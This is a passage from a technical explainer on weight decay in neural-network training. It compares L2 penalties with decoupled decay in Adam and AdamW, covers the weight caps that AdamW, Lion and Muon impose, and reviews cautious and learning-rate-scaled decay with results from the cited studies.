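Many networks have residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output. A layer with zero weights then copies its input, so pulling its weights to zero does less damage. *Learning the identity* (Arditi, Xie and colleagues, 2026) studies the simplest case, a linear network that computes (I + W₂)(I + W₁)x and is trained on labels equal to the input plus random noise. The best the network can do is copy its input. It does this when both matrices are zero, but also whenever the second layer undoes the first.

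All these solutions have the same average loss, so the data don't favor any of them. By the earlier argument, even a small amount of decay should eventually bring the weights to zero. This nearly happened when the label noise was equally strong in every direction, but the weights stayed away from zero when the noise was uneven, even with decay.

Arditi and colleagues attribute this to the random variation in the gradients from batch to batch. With finite steps, training behaves as if the loss included a small penalty on the average squared gradient. If the layers multiply a single number by a and 1/a, this penalty is proportional to a² + 1/a², which has the same form as an L2 penalty on the two factors. In higher dimensions, the penalty is smallest when the first layer stretches each direction by the fourth root of the noise variance in that direction, which is a factor of 1.41 for a variance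 of 4. By their formula, with a learning rate of 0.005, 16 dimensions and batches of 16, λ = 0.01 reduces the factor to 1.26, and no finite λ brings it to 1, where the weight is zero. Measured values in five runs closely matched their predictions. All these solutions copy the input equally well, so the choice between them doesn't affect accuracy.

When each weight matrix was replaced with a product of two matrices and trained without decay, the products collapsed to zero, while single matrices that started from the same values did not. The gradient on each factor is multiplied by the other factor, so the noise disappears only when both are zero. A similar collapse occurred in networks with ReLU units. The theory doesn't prove that training must end at zero, and the experiments used plain gradient descent with a constant learning rate and fresh examples at every step. Still, the experiments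 show that gradient noise alone can remove a product of weights, so a vanished product in a trained network is weak evidence that decay removed it.

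## Why is an L2 penalty not the same as weight decay in Adam?

Plain gradient descent moves each weight by the learning rate times its gradient. Most large models instead use optimisers such as Adam, which Diederik Kingma and Jimmy Ba introduced in 2014. Adam gives each weight its own step size. An L2 penalty and weight decay are equivalent under plain gradient descent but differ under Adam, because Adam rescales the penalty's contribution to the gradient, while weight decay shrinks the weights directly.

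### How Adam updates a weight

For each weight, Adam keeps a running average m of the gradient and a running average v of the squared gradient. With the usual settings and the latest gradient g, each step does the following:

1. Update the average gradient: m ← 0.9m + 0.1g. This mostly reflects the last ten steps or so.
2. Update the average squared gradient: v ← 0.999v + 0.001g². This reflects about the last 1,000 steps.
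3. Correct both averages for having started at zero, which makes them too small early in training.
4. Move the weight: w ← w − η × m/s, where s = √v is the gradient size.

In practice, Adam also adds a tiny number, usually 10⁻⁸, to s so that it never divides by zero.

If the gradient is 0.5 at every step, m and s are both 0.5 and the weight moves by η. If the gradient is 0.0005 at every step, the weight also moves by η. If the gradient keeps switching between 0.5 and −0.5, s is still 0.5 but m is close to zero, so the weight hardly moves. *Adaptive Gradient Methods, Normalization, and Weight Decay* (Grosse, 2021), a chapter of course notes, explains that such a rule is appealing because no single step changes a weight much, but a weight can still move a long way over 1,000 steps.

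### Two places for the pull

With an L2 penalty, g is the data gradient plus λw, and the sum goes through all four steps. When Loshchilov and Hutter wrote their paper, common software libraries offered only this version and often called it weight decay. Their alternative, AdamW, leaves the penalty out of g and shrinks the weight separately:

w ← (1 − ηλ)w − η × m/s.

This is decoupled weight decay. When the data gradient is much larger than λw, the L2 version pulls the weight toward zero by about ηλw/s per step, and AdamW pulls it by ηλw. For w = 0.1, λ = 0.1 and η = 10⁻³:

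| Gradient size s | Pull per step, L2 penalty in Adam | Pull per step, AdamW |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.000001 | 0.00001 |
| 1 | 0.00001 | 0.00001 |
| 0.1 | 0.0001 | 0.00001 |

Under the L2 penalty, weights with large gradients shrink less. The penalty doesn't depend on the training data, but the fraction of each weight it removes per step, ηλ/s, does, because s is computed from the gradients. Under AdamW, that fraction is always ηλ.

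### A weight with no data gradient

The difference is greatest for a weight that the data don't affect at all. Under the L2 penalty its gradient is λw alone, so m and s are both about λw. λ cancels in their ratio, which is about 1, so the weight starts moving toward zero at about η per step whether λ is 0.0001 or 0.1.

With η = 10⁻³, a weight that starts at 0.1 therefore needs on the order of 100 steps to get close to zero. Its decay slows a little because s still reflects the earlier, larger values of λw, so about 0.02 is left after 100 steps. AdamW with λ = 0.1 removes only 1% of the weight in that time, and the weight's half-life is about 6,900 steps.

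A weight that used to have a data gradient falls more slowly at first, because s still reflects the past gradients. Suppose s was 1 when the data gradient vanished. After that, s halves about every 1,400 steps, so the pull ηλ/s doubles over the same interval. With λ = 0.1, the weight is down to 37% of its value after about 3,600 steps, compared with 10,000 for AdamW, and the fall keeps accelerating.

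Yaguchi, Suzuki and colleagues (2018), in *Adam Induces Implicit Weight Sparsity in Rectifier Neural Networks*, proved that this decay is faster than exponential until the weight crosses zero. In one test, a weight fell from 0.2 to around 10⁻¹⁰ and then oscillated there. They also used an L2 penalty to train a network with 1,000 hidden ReLU units on handwritten digits. A ReLU unit outputs zero for many inputs, and its incoming weights get no data gradient from those examples. Adam shrank the weight vectors of 70% of the units to practically zero. Neither gradient descent with momentum nor Adam without the penalty did this to any unit. Accuracy on new digits was about 98.4% in all three cases, so the lost units weren't needed.

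*On Implicit Filter Level Sparsity in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Mehta, Kim and Theobalt, 2018) compares an L2 penalty with weight decay in an image classifier with seven convolutional layers. The table shows the setting with the lowest test error for each. An inactive filter is a unit that no longer responds to any training image.

| Data set | Placement of the pull | Inactive filters | Test error |
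|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | L2 penalty in Adam | 70% | 10.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | Decoupled decay | 40% | 11.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | L2 penalty in Adam | 47% | 36.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | Decoupled decay | 3% | 36.2% |

The L2 penalty silenced far more filters than decoupled decay, as expected from the arithmetic above, but the test errors were close. Decoupled decay also silenced some filters, which Mehta and colleagues attribute to Adam's tendency to learn filters that respond to few images. These filters get a data gradient only occasionally, while decay acts at every step.

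### Where the weight comes to rest

Suppose s has settled at a fixed value and the data gradient is h(w − c), as before. With an L2 penalty, the weight stops where

(h(w − c) + λw)/s = 0.

Dividing by s changes how fast the weight gets there but not where it stops, so the weight keeps the familiar share h/(h + λ) of c. With AdamW, only the data gradient is divided by s:

h(w − c)/s + λw = 0, so w = c × h/(h + λs).

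*Understanding and Scheduling Weight Decay* (Xie, Sato and Sugiyama, 2020) derives the same result for all directions at once. With λ = 0.1 and h = 0.01, AdamW keeps 91% of c if s = 0.01 and only 9% if s = 1. The L2 penalty keeps 9% in both cases.

A weight now has strong support if its curvature is large compared with λ times its gradient size. AdamW shrinks every weight by the same fraction per step, but two weights with the same curvature can lose very different shares of c if their gradient sizes differ. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) therefore isn't quite right to say that AdamW gives "uniform regularization across all parameters".

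The result is exact only if the Hessian H is diagonal, so that each weight has its own separate curvature. Adam rescales individual weights, but the eigenvectors of H usually mix them. In general, the weights settle at (H + λS)⁻¹Hw*, where S is a diagonal matrix of the gradient sizes, and decay no longer acts separately along each eigenvector of H.

Gradient size and curvature are also related. In linear regression with one input per weight, a batch of B examples and label noise of standard deviation σ, the gradient near the optimum is almost all noise, and its size is σ√(h/B). With λ = 0.1 and σ = 1, the shares of c that survive are:

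| Curvature h | L2 penalty | AdamW, batches of 1 | AdamW, batches of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99% | 97% | 99.7% |
| 1 | 91% | 91% | 99% |
| 0.01 | 9% | 50% | 91% |

Under these assumptions, AdamW distinguishes less sharply between steep and flat directions because its share depends on the square root of h. It also shrinks weights less with larger batches, even when the data and λ are the same.

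The units of the inputs also matter less with AdamW. In the delivery example, switching from kilometres to metres raised the kept share from 9% to 99.999%. With AdamW, the same switch raises it from 50% to 99.9%, assuming batches of one and prediction errors of about one euro. The change is smaller because multiplying an input by k multiplies h by k² but also multiplies s by k, so h/s grows only by a factor of k.

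Multiplying the whole loss by a constant has no effect on AdamW, since h and s grow by the same factor. Zhuang, Liu and colleagues (2022) confirmed this on a 110-layer image classifier in *Understanding AdamW through Proximal Methods and Scale-Freeness*. When they multiplied the loss by 10 and by 100, the best η and λ for AdamW did not change. For Adam with an L2 penalty, the best settings were completely different each time, as expected from h/(h + λ).

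For a language model, λ = 0.1 is therefore weaker than it looks. If a weight's gradient size is 10⁻⁴, for example, the weight settles under AdamW at the same value as it would under an L2 penalty of 10⁻⁵. With ten trillion training tokens, the Gaussian prior that matches this penalty has a standard deviation of 10⁻⁴. This is a hundred times wider than in the earlier calculation, but still far too narrow to represent a realistic belief about weights of size 0.01.

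### Loshchilov and Hutter's three propositions

Loshchilov and Hutter's first proposition is that an L2 penalty and weight decay are equivalent under plain gradient descent. This equivalence ties the best penalty to the learning rate η. If a certain shrinkage per step is best, the penalty has to be halved when η is doubled.

Their second proposition states that when an optimiser multiplies the gradient by a matrix, no L2 coefficient reproduces decoupled decay unless the matrix scales every weight equally. For example, suppose two weights have gradient sizes of 0.1 and 1. To match a decay of λ = 0.1, the L2 penalty would need a coefficient of 0.01 on the first weight and 0.1 on the second, so a single coefficient can't match both.

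The third proposition supplies the penalty that does match when the gradient sizes are fixed. It weights each squared weight by its own gradient size:

(λ/2) × sum over weights of s × w².

The slope of this penalty is λsw, and Adam's division by s turns it into λw, which is the decay. (The formula in the main text has an extra factor of one over the learning rate, but the proof in the appendix doesn't.) Setting the sum of this slope and the data gradient to zero gives h(w − c) + λsw = 0, whose solution is again c × h/(h + λs), so the proposition agrees with the direct derivation. An L2 penalty is the same function of the weights whatever the data, but in Adam the shrinkage it causes per step varies with the data. In AdamW the shrinkage is fixed, but the equivalent penalty depends on the data through s.

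Loshchilov and Hutter point out that the third proposition doesn't apply directly to Adam, because s changes at every step, which changes the penalty and moves the resting point. Xie and colleagues count this as a defect of AdamW, since s isn't guaranteed to become constant. *Three Mechanisms of Weight Decay Regularization* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2018) adds that if s depends on the weights, the true slope of the weighted penalty includes a term for the change in s, which the decay leaves out. AdamW therefore only approximately minimises the weighted penalty.

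In the hospital example, a changing s can matter a lot. One patient in 1,000 has a condition that adds 20 days to the stay, and λ = 0.1. If the model already predicted those stays with errors of about one day, s would be about 0.03 with batches of one patient, and the formula would give a weight of 4.8 days, or 24% of the effect. But a model that adds only 4.8 days is wrong by about 15 days for these patients, so their gradients are larger, s rises, and the weight shrinks further. Because the error multiplies both the average gradient and s, the average gradient divided by s stays near 0.03. The weight settles where λw equals this ratio, at about 0.3 days. With batches of 100, the ratio is about 0.3 and the weight settles at about 3 days. An L2 penalty of the same strength gives a weight of 0.2 days in both cases.

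The ratio cannot exceed 1, which limits how large a weight AdamW can sustain and leads to the norm constraints in the next section.

The gradient size can also change with the learning rate. *Why Gradients Rapidly Increase Near the End of Training* (2025) analyses AdamW without momentum when the gradient is at right angles to the weights, as it is in normalised layers. In this case, the gradients grow relative to the weights as the learning rate falls. Most runs lower the learning rate toward the end, so λs may rise just when the weights should be settling. However, with such a small learning rate, the weights have little time to respond to the change.

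### The experiments that introduced AdamW

The main tests by Loshchilov and Hutter used 26-layer ResNets on CIFAR-10. In the basic comparison, they trained a network with 11.6 million weights for 100 passes through the data, using a grid of learning rates and decay coefficients. They did this with a learning rate that stayed constant, dropped in steps, or fell along a cosine curve. Decoupled decay gave lower test errors than the L2 penalty with all three schedules. Adam's best results with an L2 penalty were about as good as its best results without one.

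They also trained a network with 25.6 million weights for 1,800 passes. They report a 15% relative improvement in test error, which would cut an error of 4% to 3.4%. AdamW often reached a lower training loss as well, but its test error was still lower at similar training losses, so faster optimisation doesn't explain the whole gain. They found the same pattern on ImageNet, a set of 1.2 million photographs, using shrunken copies of the images.

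Loshchilov and Hutter also wanted to make tuning easier. With an L2 penalty, the good settings lay along a diagonal of the grid, so changing only the learning rate or only the penalty made the results worse. With decoupled decay, one could tune them almost separately. Part of this benefit depends on how one writes the update. In their version, the base learning rate η doesn't multiply the decay coefficient λ. In PyTorch it does, and as *Unifying Central Flow, Rod Flow, and the Edge Coupling* (2026) notes, the decay then enters only through the product ηλ. Doubling η in PyTorch doubles the shrinkage per step but leaves the resting point at h/(h + λs). In the original version, doubling η leaves the shrinkage per step unchanged but moves the resting point, because it doubles the step from the data gradient and not the decay. Neither form makes the learning rate and the decay fully independent.

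### What later comparisons found

Several groups have confirmed the advantage on images. Zhang and colleagues found that decoupled decay did better than an L2 penalty, wherever the two differ, for two kinds of classifier trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Xie and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with the best settings for each method and got a test error of 4.90% with AdamW and 5.49% with an L2 penalty. For a 50-layer ResNet on ImageNet, the errors were 24.29% with AdamW and 30.07% with the L2 penalty. But the L2 penalty did better when they trained an LSTM, an older type of language model, on a small collection of text.

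Xie and colleagues also tried to fix AdamW's moving resting point. Dividing each weight's decay by its own s would bring the resting share back to h/(h + λ), but weights with large gradients would then shrink too slowly to reach that point during a normal run. As a compromise, they divided every weight's decay by the same average gradient size. This lowered the error to 4.52% on CIFAR-10 but only to 24.19% on ImageNet.

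Bjorck and colleagues disputed both the size of the advantage and the reason for it. They compared the methods on German-to-English translation and on an agent that learned to play Atari video games. With usual coefficients the L2 penalty did much worse, but with a small enough λ it caught up and sometimes won. In the game Breakout, the average scores over three runs were:

| λ | L2 penalty in Adam | Decoupled decay |
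|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 1 | 77 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 1 | 48 |
| 10⁻⁵ | 114 | 58 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 89 | not tested |

Without decay, the score was 52. The best λ for the L2 penalty differed between games by at least a factor of ten, whereas decoupled decay worked over a wide range. Bjorck and colleagues conclude that people may prefer AdamW because it is easier to tune, not because its best results are better.

They explain that the penalty dominates the data gradient inside Adam's averages. Suppose a weight of 0.1 has a steady data gradient of 0.001. With λ = 0.1, the penalty's gradient is 0.01, ten times as large, so Adam moves the weight toward zero at almost full speed until λw falls to 0.001. In their translation model, the ratio of gradient to weight varied by about two orders of magnitude between weights, so a λ that is harmless for some weights makes the penalty dominate the data gradient for others.

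To test this, they gave the penalty its own pair of running averages, separate from those of the data gradient. The results roughly matched decoupled decay, even though Adam's rescaling still acted on the penalty. They infer that the problem is the mixing of the two signals, not the rescaling itself. Their test supports this, but with separate averages the pull no longer depends on the size of the weight, so it resembles an L1 penalty more than weight decay. Since both methods worked about equally well, the results suggest that the exact form of the pull mattered little in these tasks, as long as it did not affect s.

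Zhuang and colleagues found that the difference between AdamW and Adam with an L2 penalty depends on the network. With batch normalisation, the best λ was zero in every case, which makes the two methods identical. This conflicts with results from Zhang and colleagues, whose batch-normalised 32-layer ResNet went from 93.63% to 94.66% accuracy on CIFAR-10 when they added decoupled decay to Adam. Without batch normalisation, AdamW clearly performed better even after careful tuning of both methods, and its lead grew with depth. Zhuang and colleagues point out that gradient sizes vary widely between layers in networks without batch normalisation, and that an L2 penalty interferes with Adam's ability to correct for these differences. They describe the link between this and AdamW's lead as a correlation and don't rule out other causes.

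The evidence from language models is thinner. *GradientStabilizer* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trained models of 130 million and 350 million weights on web text with the same settings. AdamW reached a perplexity of 24.31 on the smaller model, against 24.60 for Adam, but did slightly worse on the larger one, at 19.21 against 19.04. These runs lasted at most 6.6 billion tokens, and Huang and colleagues didn't tune either method, so a near-tie is weak evidence that it doesn't matter where the decay is applied. They also observed that gradient clipping, which caps unusually large gradients, makes Adam more sensitive to the strength of weight decay.

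AdamW has nevertheless become the default. *Navigating LLM Valley* (2026), a survey of optimisers, describes it as the standard reference for transformer language models. Loshchilov and Hutter's image experiments are a narrow basis for that status, and Aitchison's filtering theory adds only weak support. Researchers are still adjusting the rule. *Correction of Decoupled Weight Decay* (2025) makes the decay coefficient proportional to the learning rate in normalised layers, so the shrinkage per step is proportional to the square of the learning rate. The paper reports steadier weight and gradient norms than with AdamW.

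## What do AdamW, Lion and Muon minimise when weight decay is on?

With plain gradient descent, weight decay minimises the training loss plus an L2 penalty. AdamW, Lion and Muon limit the size of each update however large the gradient is, so when the gradients contain no noise, they instead minimise the training loss under a cap on the size of the weights, which depends on λ. Decay then affects only weights that would otherwise end up above the cap.

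### A weight that moves in equal steps

When the data gradient keeps its sign and changes slowly, AdamW's ratio m/s stays close to 1 or −1, whatever the size of the gradient. With decay, each step is then

w ← (1 − ηλ)w − η × sign(data gradient).

Suppose the loss is ½h(w − c)² with c positive, and the weight w starts at zero. While w is below c, the data push it up by η per step and decay pulls it down by ηλw. The net step, η(1 − λw), is upward as long as w is below 1/λ.

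- If c is at most 1/λ, the weight climbs all the way to c. Above c the data gradient changes sign and both forces push the weight down, so it stays within about one step of c.
- If c is larger than 1/λ, the climb ends at 1/λ, where the two forces cancel.

The curvature h doesn't appear in either case. With λ = 0.1, the cap is 10:

| Curvature h | Unregularised optimum c | Resting weight, gradient descent | Resting weight, equal steps |
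|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 0.99 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 0.09 | 1 |
| 10 | 100 | 99 | 10 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 9.1 | 10 |

With c = 1, decay does not shrink the weight even in the flat direction, where it shrinks by 91% under gradient descent. With c = 100, the weight in the steep direction shrinks by 90%, although the data strongly support that weight. In the hospital example, where the true effect is 20 days, the weight would stop at 10.

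The earlier resting value for AdamW, c × h/(h + λs), does depend on curvature, because it assumes that s stays fixed, as it does when noise dominates the gradient. Without noise, the gradient shrinks as the weight approaches c, s shrinks with it, and the share of c that the weight keeps rises to 1.

Support still matters when h is exactly zero, because the data then don't push at all and decay takes the weight to zero. In practice, the 10⁻⁸ that Adam adds to s makes the weight shrink gradually as h approaches zero. With λ = 0.1 and c = 1, a curvature of 10⁻⁸ keeps about 90% of the weight and a curvature of 10⁻¹⁰ keeps about 9%. In this noise-free setting, a direction is weakly supported if its curvature is small compared with 10⁻⁹, rather than with 0.1.

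### The theorem for AdamW

Xie and Li (2024), in *Implicit Bias of AdamW*, prove a version of this result for any number of weights and any loss with a continuous gradient. If AdamW converges, it converges to a point that satisfies the first-order optimality conditions of the problem

minimise L(w) subject to |wᵢ| ≤ 1/λ for every weight.

Under these conditions, each weight either has a data gradient of zero or sits at 1/λ or −1/λ with the data pushing it outward. For a convex loss, such a point has the lowest loss within the cap. For a neural network, it could also be a saddle point or a poor local minimum.

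The theorem has four main assumptions:

- Every step uses the gradient on the full data set, so there is no noise.
- The weights converge. Xie and Li don't prove that they do.
- The learning rate never rises, and the sum of all learning rates grows without limit.
- The average gradient has no longer a memory than the average squared gradient. Adam's usual settings, 0.9 and 0.999, satisfy this, and Xie and Li give an example in which AdamW converges elsewhere when the order is reversed.

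The assumption of unlimited training probably matters least. With η = 3 × 10⁻⁴ and λ = 0.1, a weight that the data pushed outward at every step would reach 9.5 after 100,000 steps, close to the cap of 10. Real training most clearly violates the assumption that there is no noise.

The proof rests on a link to an optimisation method that Marguerite Frank and Philip Wolfe published in 1956. The update with equal steps can also be written as

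w ← (1 − ηλ)w + ηλ × (−sign(data gradient)/λ).

The new weight is a weighted average of the old weight and either 1/λ or −1/λ. With many weights, the allowed region is a box in which each weight lies between −1/λ and 1/λ, and each step moves the weights a fraction ηλ of the way toward one of its corners. The Frank–Wolfe method approximates the loss as linear, finds the point of the allowed region where this approximation is lowest, and moves part of the way there. Xie and Li prove that the two methods take identical steps when the weights are inside the box and η is below 1/λ. The pull toward zero from weight decay is therefore one part of a move toward a corner that depends on the data.

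An average of two points in the box is also in the box, so the weights can't leave it. If they start outside, their distance to it shrinks exponentially. Both facts hold even with a non-convex loss and noisy gradients, as long as updates have size at most 1. AdamW can briefly exceed that limit. If a weight's gradient has been near zero for a long time and then jumps, m/s reaches 0.1/√0.001, or about 3.2. Xie and Li handle this by proving a bound on the update's average size.

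They also suggest why a separate cap on each weight might suit training better than a cap on the length of the whole weight vector. If 100 weights each need to be 1, a cap on each weight allows λ = 1, but the vector has length 10, so a cap on its length requires λ = 0.1. Their upper bound on the remaining loss for convex problems grows with 1/λ², so a smaller λ gives a weaker guarantee. Separate caps did better in a synthetic problem with 100 weights, though they built the problem to show this advantage.

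A cap also corresponds to a different prior from the Gaussian, one in which every value between −1/λ and 1/λ is equally likely and all others are impossible. This prior doesn't depend on the number of examples. Earlier, λ = 0.1 with ten trillion tokens implied that weights are about a millionth in size. With the same λ, the cap implies only that they lie between −10 and 10, which is a reasonable but very weak assumption.

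### Lion and Muon

The one-weight argument also works for other optimisers. A weight stops moving where the update equals −λw, so the data gradient there must be one that produces that update. In gradient descent the update is the gradient itself, so the gradient must be −λw, which balances the slope of an L2 penalty. If the update is only the gradient's sign, a gradient of any size can hold a weight at the cap, but a weight below the cap needs a gradient of zero. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) write this condition as a single formula for a family of optimisers that includes Lion and Muon.

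Lion, which researchers found in 2023 by automated search, moves every weight by exactly η against the sign of an averaged gradient. Its cap is also 1/λ for each weight. The sign is never larger than 1, so noise can't push a weight past the cap for long. Noise can keep a weight well below the cap, because the signs then partly cancel from step to step. The resting weight then depends on curvature, much as in AdamW.

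Muon, which Keller Jordan and colleagues introduced in 2024, treats a layer's weights as a matrix. It averages the layer's recent gradients and sets every nonzero singular value of the average to 1. The largest singular value of the weights can therefore grow by at most η per step, while decay removes a fraction ηλ of it, so it can't stay above 1/λ. This means Muon caps the largest singular value of the matrix instead of each weight. Xie and Li's argument covers Muon without momentum, because they prove their result for steps of equal size under any measure of size.

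*Scale Weight Decay and Train Better* (Apte, 2026) shows that when the loss is half the squared distance to a target matrix, Muon never reaches a target with singular values above 1/λ, whatever the momentum and starting weights. For the earlier target with singular values 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1, a decay of λ = 0.5 puts the cap at 2 and changes nothing. With λ = 2, the cap is 0.5, and the closest matrix the cap allows has singular values 0.2, 0.4, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5. The cap reduces only the large singular values, whereas ordinary decay on a product of two matrices removes the small ones first, so the usual argument that decay lowers rank doesn't carry over to this setting.

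Most large-scale recipes multiply Muon's update, but not the decay, by 0.2 times the square root of the matrix's longer side, so that Muon and AdamW can share a learning rate. This raises the cap on the largest singular value by the same factor. For a matrix of 1,024 by 2,816 weights, the factor is 10.6, so with λ = 0.1 the cap rises from 10 to 106. Scion, a relative of Muon, lets the user set the cap directly. *Correction of Decoupled Weight Decay* rewrites Scion's rule in the usual form and shows that each layer's decay coefficient is one divided by that layer's cap.

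### Do trained weights reach the cap?

A typical weight in a language model is around 0.01, a thousand times smaller than AdamW's cap at λ = 0.1. For Muon, Apte measured the root-mean-square weight, averaged over layers, in a model with 932 million weights. It was about 0.029 at the end of training with λ = 0.1. In a 1,024-by-2,816 matrix with weights of that size, the squares of the singular values sum to about 49², so no singular value can exceed about 49, which is less than half the cap of 106. Some layers may have larger weights than the average, and Apte notes that feed-forward layers in transformers can have singular values above 1/λ. But 1/λ is the cap for the unscaled update, and he scales the update in his own experiments.

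His measurements also show that the weights stay so small because the updates were almost at right angles to them. The weights would reach the cap only if every update pushed straight outward. As the learning rate falls toward zero, the predicted weight size under constant decay is the cap multiplied by the cosine of the angle between the weights and the update. The root-mean-square cap is 0.2/λ = 2 for any matrix shape, and the fitted cosine was 0.0074, so the predicted root-mean-square weight is 0.015. The run ended with weights about twice that size because it stopped before the learning rate reached zero.

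Decay must then do more than impose the cap, because turning it off raises the loss. When Chen and colleagues trained a model with a billion weights on 100 billion tokens, adding tuned decay lowered its loss on new text from 2.70 to 2.65 with AdamW and from 2.62 to 2.51 with Muon. The theorems can't explain this gain because they describe a limit that language-model training doesn't reach. The next section discusses one possible explanation, that decay raises the effective learning rate.

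### Decay only when the update agrees

Cautious weight decay, which Chen and colleagues proposed in October 2025, is one of two recent methods meant to stop decay from working against the data. It decays a weight only if the optimiser's update would also shrink it. This adds one sign comparison and no new settings.

Suppose c = 1. If the weight is at 0.5, the data push it up, so decay is off and the weight climbs to c. If the weight is at 1.5, the data push it down and decay does too. Without noise, the weight therefore settles at c for any curvature above zero, even under plain gradient descent, and there is no cap. Decay still acts when the gradient is exactly zero, so it shrinks weights that the data don't affect.

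When many solutions fit the data equally well, cautious decay and ordinary decay can end at different ones. In the earlier example, any weights with w₁ + 2w₂ = 5 fit, and ordinary decay always ends near the shortest solution, (1, 2). Cautious decay leaves the weights at (3, 1) if they start there, because neither can shrink without the other growing. From (7, −1), both weights can shrink together, and they move along the line of solutions to about (5, 0). Cautious decay therefore tends to end at solutions where no weight can shrink without another growing, and these aren't necessarily the shortest.

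Chen and colleagues prove that, in the limit of very small steps, training settles where the gradient of the original loss is zero. The proof covers gradient descent, Adam and the family that includes Lion and Muon, and it assumes gradients without noise. With noise, the sign of the update flips from step to step, so a weight resting at c would still decay about half the time, and the pull toward zero would return at about half its strength.

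They tested the method on models of 338 million, 986 million and 2 billion weights, trained on 20 tokens per weight. They tuned the settings for ordinary decay and reused them for cautious decay, which if anything favours ordinary decay. Cautious decay gave a lower final loss at every size with AdamW, Lion and Muon, but the gain could be small. For the 338-million-weight model with AdamW, the loss was 3.0136 with ordinary decay and 3.0059 with cautious decay. The gain was much larger for the billion-weight model trained on 100 tokens per weight, where cautious decay lowered the loss from 2.65 to 2.56 with AdamW and from 2.51 to 2.42 with Muon.

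To check whether the gain came only from decaying less, they decayed a random selection of weights at each step, using the same share of weights as in the cautious version. The loss rose to 2.82 with AdamW and 2.73 with Muon, worse than with either full decay or none. This is odd, because a selection that changes at every step should average out to ordinary decay with a smaller λ, so its loss should lie between those two. The test is therefore weak evidence about why the method works.

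An independent result agrees with the main comparison. *IMU-1* (Grigorev, 2026) added cautious decay to a variant of Muon in a model with 70 million weights, and the training loss fell from 3.156 to 3.125. This comparison didn't include a separate search for the best ordinary decay. Grigorev then used cautious decay in a model with 430 million weights.

### Fading the pull with the learning rate

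Apte, a researcher at JPMorganChase, proposed scaled weight decay for Muon in July 2026. It multiplies λ by the current learning rate divided by its peak value, so the fraction of each weight lost per step becomes

λη²/η_max instead of λη.

Learning rates usually fall to about a tenth of their peak by the end of training, and λ now falls with them. Under gradient descent with h = 0.01 and a starting λ of 0.1, a weight settles at 9% of c if decay is constant. With scaled decay, λ falls to 0.01 by the end, and the resting point rises to 50% of c. Whether the weight gets there depends on how many steps remain, because a low learning rate also slows its recovery. *Why Gradients Rapidly Increase Near the End of Training* had proposed the same rule in 2025, but to stop gradients from growing late in training.

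Apte proves that training with scaled decay approaches points where the gradient of the original loss is zero, to the same extent as training without decay. For Muon, an error that depends on the gradient noise remains, with or without decay. The proofs assume that the weights stay bounded and that the learning rate falls to zero at a suitable speed over unlimited training. Apte's own runs end with the learning rate at a tenth of its peak, so the guarantee doesn't strictly cover them.

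The experiments used mixture-of-experts models, in which each token passes through only some of the weights, called the active ones. Apte trained four sizes on 18 to 197 billion tokens, with λ = 0.1 and the same learning rates for both methods:

| Total weights | Active weights | Best loss, constant decay | Best loss, scaled decay | Fewer steps to match constant decay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 73 million | 30 million | 3.350 | 3.297 | 21.7% |
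| 265 million | 95 million | 2.971 | 2.915 | 27.5% |
| 520 million | 180 million | 2.799 | 2.754 | 26.5% |
| 932 million | 310 million | 2.675 | 2.630 | 29.4% |

The largest model reached a loss of 2.675 after 264,000 steps with scaled decay and 374,000 steps with constant decay. Under constant decay, the size of the weights fell by about 60% from its early peak. Under scaled decay, it stayed nearly flat and ended more than five times larger than under constant decay.

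*Correction of Decoupled Weight Decay* derives the same stable size with a simpler argument. If updates have a fixed size and become independent of the weights, the squared length of the weight vector settles at a value proportional to η/λ, where η is the learning rate. This value falls with the learning rate if λ is constant, and stays the same if λ falls in proportion to η. Apte's measurements show that Muon's updates have a small component pointing away from zero, so independence is only an approximation.

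A much larger model has used a similar rule. Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling* describes a model with 975 billion weights, 41 billion of them active, which the company trained on 45 trillion tokens. The machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka reports that the company used Muon for the large matrices and tied decay to the square of the learning rate. According to Apte, the company found that this kept the overall weight size stable across training runs of different lengths. The rule is evidently usable at that scale, but stable weights don't show that it trains a model better than well-tuned constant decay.

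### How much survives tuning

Apte's comparison gave both methods the same λ. Scaled decay removes about 73% as much in total as constant decay over a run whose learning rate follows a cosine curve down to a tenth of its peak. If λ = 0.1 was too strong for these models, part of the gain could come from decaying less, which a smaller constant λ would also do.

In November 2026, Xin (2026), in *Tune the Baseline First*, tested this on small mixture-of-experts models by searching for the best settings for each method separately. The loss is in bits per byte of new text:

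| Active weights | Lead of scaled decay, shared settings | Lead after tuning both | Share of the lead that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.9 million | 0.035 | 0.0036 | 10% |
| 3.9 million | 0.031 | 0.0040 | 13% |
| 15 million | 0.024 | 0.0051 | 21% |

At the smallest size, Xin also tuned the learning rate and repeated the comparison with four random starts. Scaled decay did better in all four, by 0.0026 on average. It matched constant decay with 1.52 times less computation under the shared settings, but with 1.03 times less after tuning.

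The best values of ηλ suggest an explanation for the rest of the gain. The best value for constant decay was about a fifth of the shared setting, so the baseline had been decaying far too strongly. The best value for scaled decay was about 1.4 times the best value for constant decay. This is close to the ratio of 1.36 that would give both methods the same total decay over the run, though the uncertainty is wide enough that the two best values could be equal. When Xin held the learning rate constant for most of training and lowered it only at the end, the ratio was 0.29, which none of her hypotheses predicted.

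The remaining lead grows with model size, and Apte's models had up to 20 times as many active weights as Xin's largest, so a real advantage at larger scale is plausible. But the trend rests on three sizes, with a single random start at the two larger ones, where some of the best settings lay outside the range Xin tried. Apte chose λ = 0.1 because recent open models such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro use it, so his results show a gain over a common recipe, but not how much of that gain a smaller constant λ would have achieved.

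All these comparisons rank methods mainly by the loss at the end of pretraining. Cautious and scaled decay both aim to minimise that loss without a bias toward small weights, which is an advantage only if the bias has no benefits elsewhere. Han and colleagues found that stronger constant decay gave a higher pretraining loss but led to gains in later training, which suggests that the bias can help. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned two existing models with cautious decay and found small gains on most tests, but those models had not been pretrained with it. Apte leaves the effect of scaled decay on later training to future work.

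## What does weight decay do in normalised networks and large language models?

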